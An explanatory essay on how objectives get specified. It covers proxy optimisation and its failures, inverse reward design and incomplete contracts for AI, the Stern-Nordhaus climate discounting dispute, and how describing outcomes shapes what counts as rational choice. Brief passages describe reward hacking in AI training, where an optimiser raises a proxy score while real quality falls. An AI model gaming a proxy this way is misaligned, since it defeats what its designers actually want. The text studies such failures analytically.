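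The client still knows things the analyst doesn't. An admiral, for example, may know how many lost ships he would accept to get a cargo through. McKean divided the work by having the client describe the general objectives and the researcher choose the criterion. That seems right when the researcher only has to find the measurement that best tracks an agreed aim. It is less clearly right when the measurement also settles a trade-off the client has never considered, such as ships against cargo, because the analyst has no special authority on that. Hitch admitted that operations research had no theory for choosing the best criterion, but he thought its practitioners knew enough in many cases to tell good criteria from very bad ones.

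### How a proxy can help and then harm

The ships in harbour score perfectly on a criterion that is reasonable for ships at sea. A proxy can also be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose a workshop has ten hours a day to divide between repairing machines (a hours) and checking that the repairs will hold (b hours). The owner wants to maximise √a + √b, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before. Repair hours are easy to count, so she tells the staff to maximise a.

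| Hours (a, b) | Proxy, a | Wanted value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | 2 | 4.24 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 4.47 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 4.24 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

The instruction works at first because the workshop was doing too little repairing. Up to (5, 5), each hour moved to repairing raises both the proxy and the wanted value. After that, each further hour lowers the wanted value, and by (8, 2) it is back where it started. The losses also grow larger than the gains were. Moving the first hour, from (2, 8) to (3, 7), adds 0.14, while moving the last, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), subtracts 0.84.

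An owner who checked the results only in the first week would see the proxy and the wanted value rise together. She could reasonably conclude that the proxy was good, and the staff would then do more of what had worked. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI training, where a high proxy score accompanies real quality early on but later stops doing so. Researchers call the later stage reward hacking.

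### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

The workshop can lose only so much, because checking can't fall below zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when the loss has no such limit. In their model, the state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each thing a person cares about. These are called attributes, and the model makes the following assumptions about them:

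- The person's utility U is continuous, and more of any attribute always raises it.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C measures the use of resources. C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one thing means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- A machine receives a fixed proxy, which is continuous, rises with each attribute that it includes, and leaves out at least one.
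- The machine changes the world gradually, and its proxy score eventually gets as close as one likes to the highest possible score, or grows without limit if there is no highest.

The theorem concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have a utility of at least u. Suppose that, leaving the floors aside, this set is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u. The theorem is that this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every such proxy and every attribute that the proxy leaves out, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation will bring utility down to u or below. (If the proxy score keeps returning to its highest level without settling there, utility keeps falling that low without necessarily staying there.)

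The main step of the proof starts with the set of possible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. Shifting a small amount of resources in that state from a neglected attribute to one the proxy includes raises the score further, so the new state must have a utility below u. A machine that keeps improving its score will therefore end up with a higher score than any state worth u or more. This step requires that the neglected attribute can still fall, which is why the theorem needs a low floor.

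As an example of the floor's effect, let a be a firm's spending on fast vans and b its bank balance, both in thousands of pounds, with a + b = 10. Let utility be −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so that each further pound of overdraft reduces utility more than the last. The proxy is a. At (5, 5), utility is about −0.01. With an overdraft limit of 5, the proxy's optimum is (15, −5), where utility is about −148. With a limit of 10, it is (20, −10), where utility is about −22,000. If the bank will lend without limit, the loss is unbounded.

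Suppose instead that utility is a + b. Moving money from the bank to the vans then leaves utility at 10 however much is moved, so the trade-off never gets worse and the compactness condition fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give sufficient conditions for the theorem to apply: the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, each always uses at least some minimum of resources per unit, and the utility gained per unit of resource never rises and eventually approaches zero.

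Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens with any other pair. These results are calculated from a model, not measured on a real website. If none of the four can go below zero, the loss is serious but bounded. The highest possible utility is then 20, with five units of each, and a system that puts everything into two of them ends at about 14.1.

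Several of the theorem's assumptions often fail in ordinary life. Many neglected things cannot fall very far, because the law sets a minimum, a worker can quit, or there is nothing left to take. People and machines also usually stop well before they have pushed a proxy as far as it will go; the mechanic, for example, goes home after four hours. Attributes do not always compete, since a better diagnosis may make a repair both quicker and more reliable. And people revise instructions that are going badly, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed proxy. But a proxy can do harm without meeting all the conditions. The workshop at (10, 0) is worse off than when it started, even though the theorem does not imply that its losses are unlimited.

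### Limiting or revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two ways that relaxing the assumptions can make a proxy safe. If the machine could hold every neglected attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a real gain, though a designer who could list all those attributes would hardly need a proxy. Alternatively, the designer could keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained by spending one more unit of resource on it. As long as the machine wastes no resources, optimising a proxy made of the attributes with the highest sensitivities increases utility near the current state.

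In the workshop, the sensitivity of repairs is 1/(2√a) and the sensitivity of checking is 1/(2√b). At (2, 8) these are 0.35 and 0.18, so the owner is right to tell the staff to do more repairs. At (5, 5) they are equal, and she should withdraw the instruction. She can do this only if she notices in time and the staff still listen to her.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider objectives that score outcomes and that a designer fixes in advance. They ask how much information about the designer's preferences such an objective must contain if a very capable agent is to pursue it safely. Their answer is a lower bound, in bits, of

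(1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

Here v is the lowest acceptable value. The number w is the value from optimising the best objective chosen with no information, plus half the standard deviation of the result. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. It is divided by p because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable and so has to provide for many contingencies.

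Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information is prohibitive, but it depends heavily on v, w and p. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. For a program that runs an electricity grid, they suggest terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. But finding some safe outcome can take far less information than describing one in full, so terabytes would be the right figure only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

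The basic version of the theorem also assumes that we can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. But people's values for different outcomes are related, since someone who dreads a blackout on Monday will dread one on Tuesday too. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still allows no inference from one group to another. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can provide, some proxy will do better than acting without information if the agent optimises that proxy only gently.

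### Treating the objective as evidence

Gentle optimisation gives up some of what a capable agent could do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent instead treat the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants. They observe that a designer writes an objective with certain situations in mind. She is likely to choose one that leads to good behaviour in those situations, but her choice is little evidence of what she wants in others.

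Suppose the repair firm is programming a computer to dispatch parts. It considers only two formulas for the computer to minimise, cost alone and cost plus £20 for each hour the customer waits. It tests them on days when the valley road is flooded and every customer has a machine standing idle. On those days, as before, the truck costs £60 and takes 14 hours, while the van costs £150 and takes three. The computer sends the truck under the first formula and the van under the second. The firm chooses the second formula. What might the firm want?

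The inference rule has two steps. First, the probability that a designer with true objective w* writes the proxy w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × the expected true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at choosing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible true objective given w̃ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a designer who held it would have written w̃. Calculating that second probability requires dividing by the total over all the proxies the designer might have written, so it depends on the alternatives.

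Take β = 0.01 per pound and three true objectives that are equally probable beforehand:

| What the firm wants | True value of truck, van | Chance of writing the second formula | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | −60, −150 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Low cost and short waits | −340, −210 | 0.79 | 42% |
| Low cost, and short waits for idle machines only | −340, −210 | 0.79 | 42% |

The choice of formula is evidence that waiting matters, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two rows, because every machine in the trials was idle. A program that makes this inference can therefore identify its uncertainty about what to do for the farmer who says that tomorrow is soon enough.

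The agent still needs a way to act on that uncertainty. Averaging over the possible objectives is the same as optimising their mean as if the mean were certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the agent choose the plan that does best under the worst of the objectives it considers plausible. In the farmer's case on a flooded day, the worst value for the truck is −340 and for the van −210, so the program sends the van, whereas the dispatcher would have sent the truck. Sending the van wastes £90 if the farmer really doesn't mind.

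They tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map also has lava on 5 per cent of its squares, which the designer did not anticipate. Because the training map has no lava, the weight on lava doesn't affect behaviour there. The inference therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before, and a cautious robot goes round it. In a second version, the robot has two sensors that agree in training, but during the test one registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. The cautious robot heads for the target on which both sensors agree.

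In two harder versions, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. Overall, the inferring robot ran into lava less often than one that optimised the proxy literally. All the methods did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it was quite likely to mistake some lava for the target.

This shows that the idea can work, but the experimenters generated the proxies themselves, without human designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Their method is limited to objectives that are weighted sums of features, so it can fail if no such sum comes close to what the designer wants.

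### Does the agent need to know how the objective was written?

The inference depends on an account of how the designer came to write the objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that we know, among other things, the proxy, the options the designer chose from, and how the agent behaves under each. If this account is wrong, the conclusions may be wrong too. If the repair firm's manager copied the second formula from another company's manual, for example, his choice is no evidence about what he wants, and the probability in each row of the table should stay at one third. A program that assumed a deliberate choice would cut the probability that he cares only about cost to 16 per cent. His choice would also be no evidence if he had considered only one formula.

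Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their model of the designer's errors is simple, and they list biased errors for later work. Bias matters because more evidence does not correct it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has a designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments, and assumes that the proxies are independent given what she really wants. If she forgets the same thing every time, or starts each proxy by editing the last, the agent will count one mistake as several pieces of evidence.

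A fair reply is that reading the objective literally also requires an assumption, and a less plausible one, that the designer got it right for every situation the agent will ever meet. Some of the conclusions also hold even when the model has large errors. In Lavaland, the robot remains uncertain about lava for any value of β and any list of alternative proxies, as long as the designer judged proxies only by how they behaved in training. That condition is the weak point, because if she had thought about lava and decided that it was harmless, the robot would ignore her decision.

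Recent work has loosened some of these assumptions but still depends on them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) deals with users whose understanding of a task differs from the agent's. Such a user may leave out a subgoal because she believes any sensible plan would achieve it. The agent can look for such omissions, but it needs a model of how she understands the task. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt to an AI agent as an incomplete statement of intent. The prompt leaves out, among other things, the alternatives the user rejected. Inverse reward design depends on information about those alternatives, and someone who types a request in a hurry may never have considered any.

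### Incomplete contracts

People have long acted on incomplete instructions without a mathematical model of the person who wrote them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a misspecified reward to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance. Economists and lawyers agree that writing one is usually impossible. The parties can't think of everything, drafting costs money, and a court can't enforce a term about something that nobody can verify. The parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to learn more and renegotiate later. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither party meant it to require payment for rotten peas.

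Most of these reasons apply to written objectives as well, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecification as routine, even for good engineers. They also borrow a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about agents with several tasks, only some of which are measurable. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the others, so it can be better to reward them weakly or not at all. A school may therefore prefer to pay a teacher a fixed salary rather than pay by test scores. Likewise, the workshop owner might do better to pay a flat wage than to pay for hours of repair, if her staff would then divide their time sensibly.

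Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room and finds a vase in her path. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over, but the worker walks round it, even though her contract does not mention vases. They explain this by *implied terms*. She knows that a court might charge her for the damage, that she might lose her job and reputation, and that she would feel guilty. Laws and customs fill the gap in the contract, and both parties knew this when they agreed to it.

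This does not require her to know how her employer drafted the contract or which other versions he considered, so to that extent it avoids the objection to inverse reward design. But it requires a great deal of other knowledge that no fixed rule about vases can replace. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients, who may then care about it very much.

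The two approaches also differ in aim, since inverse reward design tries to recover what a particular designer wants, while implied terms reflect what a community would condemn. If an employer secretly hates the vase, no custom would reveal that held value. When in doubt, the worker can ask him, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

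## How the discount rate decides the answer in climate economics

Even when everyone agrees on the general form of an objective, one or two numbers in it can determine the conclusion. Climate economists had a public dispute of this kind over the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government led by the economist Nicholas Stern. The Review called for immediate and drastic cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, which it estimated would cost about 1 per cent of world output a year. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first economic models of climate change, thought the cuts should start small and become steeper later.

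Both used *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the climate with a model of the economy. They calculate how much emissions will raise temperatures, how much output the world will lose as a result, and how much it would cost to emit less. Nordhaus's model is DICE, and Stern's team used PAGE. Governments use these models to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, which is the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, converted into a sum of money today. They can then set a carbon tax at that level. The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that Nordhaus's recommendations were consistent with a social cost of about $20 a ton or less, and Stern's with more than $200.

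### The Ramsey rule

Most of the harm from a ton emitted today arrives decades later, so the models have to compare dollars at different dates. Most of them rank policies by adding up, over all future years t,

e^(−δt) × C_t^(1−η) / (1 − η),

where C_t is consumption per person in year t. (When η is 1, the logarithm of C_t replaces the fraction.)

The discount rate follows from this formula. An extra dollar of consumption in year t adds e^(−δt) × C_t^(−η) to the total, while an extra dollar today adds C_0^(−η). If consumption grows steadily at a rate g, then C_t = C_0 × e^(gt), and dividing the first amount by the second gives

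e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

A dollar therefore loses value with each year of delay at the rate r = δ + ηg. Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the same Frank Ramsey who measured utility with lotteries. Its terms are:

- δ, the *rate of pure time preference*, is how much less a year's delay makes someone's welfare count, however rich or poor they are. For a government choosing a policy this is an ethical matter, although economists also estimate it from how people save.
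- η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. This is ethical when it weighs rich people's gains against poor people's. Economists also estimate it from how people deal with risk.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person. This is an empirical forecast. In the United States it has historically been 1.5 to 2 per cent a year.

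Someone who minds inequality more, and so has a higher η, will usually want to spend less on preventing climate change, because the model projects that later generations will be richer than we are. The effect can reverse if their consumption is uncertain, since η also measures aversion to risk and they might turn out to be poor. Pindyck reports that in most models this reversal happens only if η is above about 4.

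### What Stern and Nordhaus assumed

Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity will die out, and η at 1. With growth of about 1.3 per cent, the discount rate is 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, and with growth of about 2 per cent his rate is 5.5 per cent.

Suppose that a ton of something emitted today will do $1 million of damage in exactly 100 years. At Stern's rate, preventing it is worth 1,000,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰ today, or about $249,000. At Nordhaus's rate it is worth about $4,700, which is 53 times less. The middle rows of this table change Stern's assumptions to Nordhaus's one at a time:

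| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| With Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| With his η as well | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

Most of the gap comes from δ and η. Changing the growth forecast in the last row divides the value by about four, but only because η is already 2 by then. If we had changed the forecast first, it would have halved the value.

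Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that the Review's recommendations depend decisively on its near-zero discounting. Pindyck notes that Stern and Nordhaus also differed over the cost of cutting emissions, how temperature responds to emissions, and how much damage warming does. But in a later paper, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he calls the discount rate the main reason their conclusions differed. The costs of cutting emissions begin now and most of the benefits come in the distant future, so the effect of a small change in the rate compounds over many years.

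Stern's team replied that their case never rested mainly on this calculation. *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (2007) describes models that aggregate the whole economy over centuries as inevitably simplistic, and gives priority to the Review's detailed analysis of physical impacts, such as rising seas and extreme weather. That analysis is good evidence that warming will do harm, but it doesn't establish how much a government should give up now to prevent the harm. Any answer to that question gives some weight to people who live later, whether or not anyone states it.

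### Prescribing the rate or fitting it

Stern chose δ on ethical grounds. He argued that people's welfare should not count for less because they are born later, so the only acceptable reason for a positive δ is that future people may never exist.

Many philosophers agree with him, but other ethical views imply different discount rates. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complain that the Review ignored agent-relative ethics, a tradition going back to David Hume that lets people give more weight to those closer to them. On this view we may discount the welfare of distant generations. Beckerman and Hepburn think it is also likely to match public attitudes around the world. Pindyck doubts that economists have much to say on the matter. He imagines John, who saves a tenth of his income for the education of grandchildren not yet born, and Jane,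 who has the same income and spends it on sports cars, boats and expensive wines. Many people would call John more ethical, but that judgment would come from their own values, not from economics.

We can also test a prescribed objective by applying it to a different decision. Under the Ramsey rule, a society should save until its discount rate equals the return on capital. Suppose that capital returns 4 per cent a year and that saving is the only source of growth. With Stern's δ and η, the rule requires 4 = 0.1 + g, so consumption should grow by 3.9 per cent a year. People would then have to save 3.9/4, or 97.5 per cent, of their income. The economist Partha Dasgupta raised this objection to the Review. Nordhaus's parameters give about 31 per cent. The figure for Stern is much lower if technical progress makes later people richer without any saving, but the example shows that a δ that sounds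 fair can imply enormous sacrifices for the earliest generations.

Nordhaus instead chose δ and η so that the discount rate in his model matches the returns people receive on their investments. The main argument for this is opportunity cost. If capital earns 5.5 per cent, $4,700 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century. Spending $10,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century would therefore do less for the victims than investing the $10,000 for them. This is a strong argument if somebody will invest the money, leave it alone for 100 years and give it to the people who suffer the damage. Otherwise it shows only that the victims *could* be compensated.

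Fitting the discount rate to the market also doesn't determine δ and η individually. With growth at 2 per cent, a δ of 0.1 per cent and an η of 2.7 give 5.5 per cent, the same rate as Nordhaus's values. The two pairs give different rates once growth changes. If consumption stopped growing, Nordhaus's planner would discount at 1.5 per cent and the other planner at 0.1 per cent.

The market return may also reflect only some people's behaviour. In one theory of growth, the Ramsey equation describes how capitalists save. *Discounting Nordhaus* argues that, on this theory, a modeller who takes the planner's parameters from market returns gives the planner the preferences of capitalists. People who own no capital, including everyone not yet born, would then have no influence on the discount rate.

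So the argument is largely over whether the objective should be prescribed or fitted. Stern wrote down what he thought a government ought to value. Nordhaus took a fitted utility and used it as the stated objective of a planner who acts for everyone. A fit to the market may predict saving very well, but the planner's use of it needs a further argument, because people who save for their own old age are not deciding how much a stranger in 2125 should count. (Whether their choices reveal even their own values is also disputed.)

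Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's low rate, but pointed out that we are much less sure than we might think about which interest rate to use. Uncertainty about the rate tends to lower it. Suppose that future returns are equally likely to be 1.4 or 5.5 per cent. The expected value today of $1 million in a century is then the average of $249,000 and $4,700, or about $127,000. The single rate that gives the same value is 2.1 per cent, well below the two rates' average of 3.45 per cent. Averaging in this way makes sense if we don't know how the economy will perform, but it's less clear that we should do it when we know the facts and disagree about what we owe our descendants.

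### Pindyck's charge against the models

Pindyck drew a harsher conclusion than either side, arguing that modellers can use integrated assessment models to get almost any result they want. They can usually move the social cost of carbon from a few dollars a ton to several hundred by changing only the discount rate. Someone who already favours a strict policy can pick a low rate and present the output as science.

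Pindyck adds that for a given set of parameters, it makes little difference whether one uses DICE or PAGE. Once we have decided on the discount rate, he says, the model is "almost a distraction". Hitch had similarly found that the criterion mattered more than the mathematical model.

This last claim is hard to reconcile with Pindyck's other main complaint, that the models' damage functions are made up. In DICE, warming of T degrees multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), and he says that no theory or data support this form over one with T³ in place of T². If π₁ is zero and π₂ is chosen so that each version loses 3 per cent of output at three degrees, then at six degrees the version with the square loses 11 per cent and the version with the cube loses 20 per cent. The discount rate therefore determines the answer only among models with similar damage assumptions.

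One reply to Pindyck is that Stern and Nordhaus published their parameters. This allowed Pindyck to say that Stern would have found a low social cost with Nordhaus's assumptions, and Nordhaus a much higher one with Stern's. Two officials who gave only their opinions would have been harder to compare. The reply is weaker for large models, which Pindyck describes as hard to evaluate and sometimes poorly documented, and published parameters don't help a minister who sees only the final number.

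Another reply is *sensitivity analysis*, in which the modeller reruns the model with different inputs and reports how the answer changes. Readers can then see the results at other discount rates, which makes a convenient choice of rate much harder to hide, but they can't learn from this which rate is right. Some modellers go further, giving each uncertain input a probability distribution and running the model many times. Pindyck objects that the distributions are arbitrary too. He took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should be willing to pay to avoid the warming.

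Pindyck himself proposes asking experts about catastrophes and putting their answers into a very simple model. In his example, output 50 years from now has a 20 per cent chance of falling by 10 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of falling by 30 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of falling by 50 per cent. The expected loss is 7.5 per cent of output. Discounted over the 50 years, that comes to 3.7 per cent at Stern's rate and 0.5 per cent at Nordhaus's. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but Pindyck accepts that the result still depends on the discount rate and suggests using a range of rates.

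If the rate is a matter of judgement, modellers could also ask many people to judge it. For *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 experts, who recommended long-term rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with a mean of 2.27 per cent. At those extremes, our $1 million of damage is worth either $1 million today or $73. Most of the experts did not base their recommendations on the simple Ramsey rule, yet more than three-quarters would accept the median rate of 2 per cent. That agreement counts against the idea that a modeller can defend any rate equally well. But using a survey to set the rate is another way of fitting an objective, this time to the opinions of people who study discounting, and they have no special authority over how much later generations should count.

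### Recent estimates and US policy

In the United States, an interagency working group initially settled on a discount rate of 3 per cent, a middling figure that, according to Pindyck, its members could all live with. Its central estimate of the social cost of carbon was $21 a ton in 2010 and $33 in 2013. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates for a ton emitted in 2020:

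| Discount rate in the near term | Social cost of carbon |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 |
| 2.0% | $190 |
| 1.5% | $340 |

The agency had also revised its models of climate and damage, so the lower rates explain only part of the increase since 2013. It based its central rate of 2 per cent on the interest that government bonds had paid. Nordhaus also used market data, but he looked at the return on capital, which is higher. A modeller who fits the rate to market data therefore still has to choose which data to use.

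The 2023 version of DICE, which Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, puts the social cost of carbon at about $50 a ton under its best policy. The energy economist Bill Hogan cites their work for the claim that discount rates still explain most of the differences between estimates.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates, and told the Environmental Protection Agency to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. That May, the White House told agencies to avoid putting a money value on emissions unless a statute required it. An article published the following winter by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributed much of the volatility in the estimates to discount rates and called the choice of rate "inherently unscientific". That is a reasonable description of choosing δ, though not of forecasting growth.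 But agencies can't avoid the choice by leaving emissions out, because adding up the costs and benefits of a power station without valuing its emissions gives the same total as setting the social cost of carbon at zero.

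## How the description of outcomes and states shapes what counts as rational

Stern and Nordhaus put different numbers into the same formula. Before choosing numbers, a modeller has to decide which outcomes to treat as the same and which states to distinguish. These decisions can determine whether a person's choices look rational.

The economist Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple. If the fruit basket holds only one, she politely takes nothing, but if it also holds a second, she takes the apple she would otherwise have left. No utility function on the three options (taking nothing or taking either apple) fits both choices, because taking nothing would need a higher number than taking that apple at one dinner and a lower number at the other.

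The guest's choices seem inconsistent only because y stands for two different outcomes. With one apple in the basket, y means taking the last apple, and with two it means taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else. If we treat these as separate outcomes, the choices fit a utility function that assigns 2 to taking an apple and leaving one, 1 to taking nothing, and 0 to taking the last apple.

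Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The example supports this, because a guest who was just indecisive about apples could have made the same choices, and only our knowledge of manners gives us a reason to redescribe the polite guest's options.

Sometimes an extra option changes what a person believes. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept, but if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, you stay at home. You preferred tea to staying at home when you assumed that nobody in the house took drugs. The offer of cocaine is evidence that people there do, and tea in such a house is a different outcome from the one you preferred.

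*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses both examples and accounts for the apple case without redescribing the outcomes. It uses a list of pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that some norm forbids on that menu. A choice is rational if the chosen option ranks at least as high as every *permitted* option. The list forbids y when the menu is x and y, so the guest's choices are consistent. This suits a guest who would enjoy the apple just as much in either case and holds back only out of politeness. But the method accepts almost any list, and if the list forbids everything a person did not choose, any behaviour is rational. Bossert and Suzumura say that they do not endorse arbitrary norms, but they leave others to decide which norms are genuine.

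### Allais's lotteries

Redescription can also rescue choices that involve chance. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets at random. You choose between A and B, and then, as a separate problem, between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
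| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. Expected utility theory forbids this combination. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of one and five million dollars. Preferring A to B means that

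u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5). Preferring D to C means that 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1). No utility function can satisfy both.

The table also shows that these people violate Savage's sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so by this principle those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. Savage admitted that he had chosen A and D himself when he first saw the problem, with smaller prizes. After setting it out by tickets, he decided that he preferred C to D and had corrected a mistake.

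Others stand by their preferences and say that the table leaves out regret. If you choose B and draw ticket 1, you get nothing after turning down a certain million, and you may regret it for years. If you choose D and get nothing, you can tell yourself that you would probably have got nothing anyway. Suppose that u(1) is 1, u(5) is 1.2, and getting nothing with this regret has a utility of −2. Then B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 that A is worth. D is worth 0.12 and C is worth 0.11, so preferring A to B and D to C is no longer contradictory.

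However, the redescription removes the contradiction only if the chooser regrets giving up a certainty more than giving up a chance. Someone who chose D and drew ticket 1 has also missed a million dollars, since C would have paid it. If regret depended only on the missed prize, it would be the same after D as after B, and subtracting the same amount from both would leave the contradiction in place.

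### Which differences may count

Modellers who describe outcomes coarsely will call the polite guest irrational, but if they may split outcomes however they like, nobody is ever irrational. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The transitivity axiom rules out such cycles. But if we count "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different outcomes, Jack ranks the first above y, y above z, and z above the second. This ranking of four outcomes contains no cycle, and any other cycle can be removed the same way.

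We can't avoid the trick by ignoring context altogether. The chapter quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that a description include "everything that matters to the agent". Few people have a preference between coffee and beer in general, because their preference depends on whether they are eating cereal at seven in the morning or have just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that a modeller should treat two outcomes as different if some difference between them could justify preferring one to the other, and as the same otherwise. Under this rule, taking the last apple is a different outcome from taking one of several, because taking the last one is rude. Jack's outcomes count as the same unless he can explain why it matters what else was on offer.

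In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If cowardice is a good reason to think worse of staying at home, then staying at home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, and his preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise, they do form a cycle and are irrational.

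Broome's rule therefore makes consistency depend on a theory of what is worth caring about, which the axioms had seemed not to require. A modeller must decide which preferences are reasonable before checking even transitivity. Some philosophers, following Hume, hold that no preference is irrational by itself, and on their view the rule lets any difference distinguish two outcomes.

Allais's regret is a harder case than the apple. Someone who took B for good reasons and lost to a one-in-a-hundred chance made no mistake, so one could argue that she has nothing to regret. But regret is unpleasant even when it is unjustified, and it is rational to avoid unpleasant feelings, so regret passes Broome's test, at least for people who would feel it. We could identify them by offering a pill that prevents regret. If someone takes the pill and still prefers A to B and D to C, regret was not her reason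 for those preferences.

### Is risk part of the outcome?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such a person can be perfectly rational, and may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread out as well as how good each one is. In Buchak's theory, a gamble's value starts with the utility of its worst outcome. Each step up to the next better outcome adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and an even chance of a gain adds only a quarter of that gain.

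Take r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, one million and five million be 0, 1 and 2. Then A is worth 1, and the other gambles are worth

- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So this person prefers A to B and D to C, and she does so without any regret in the outcomes.

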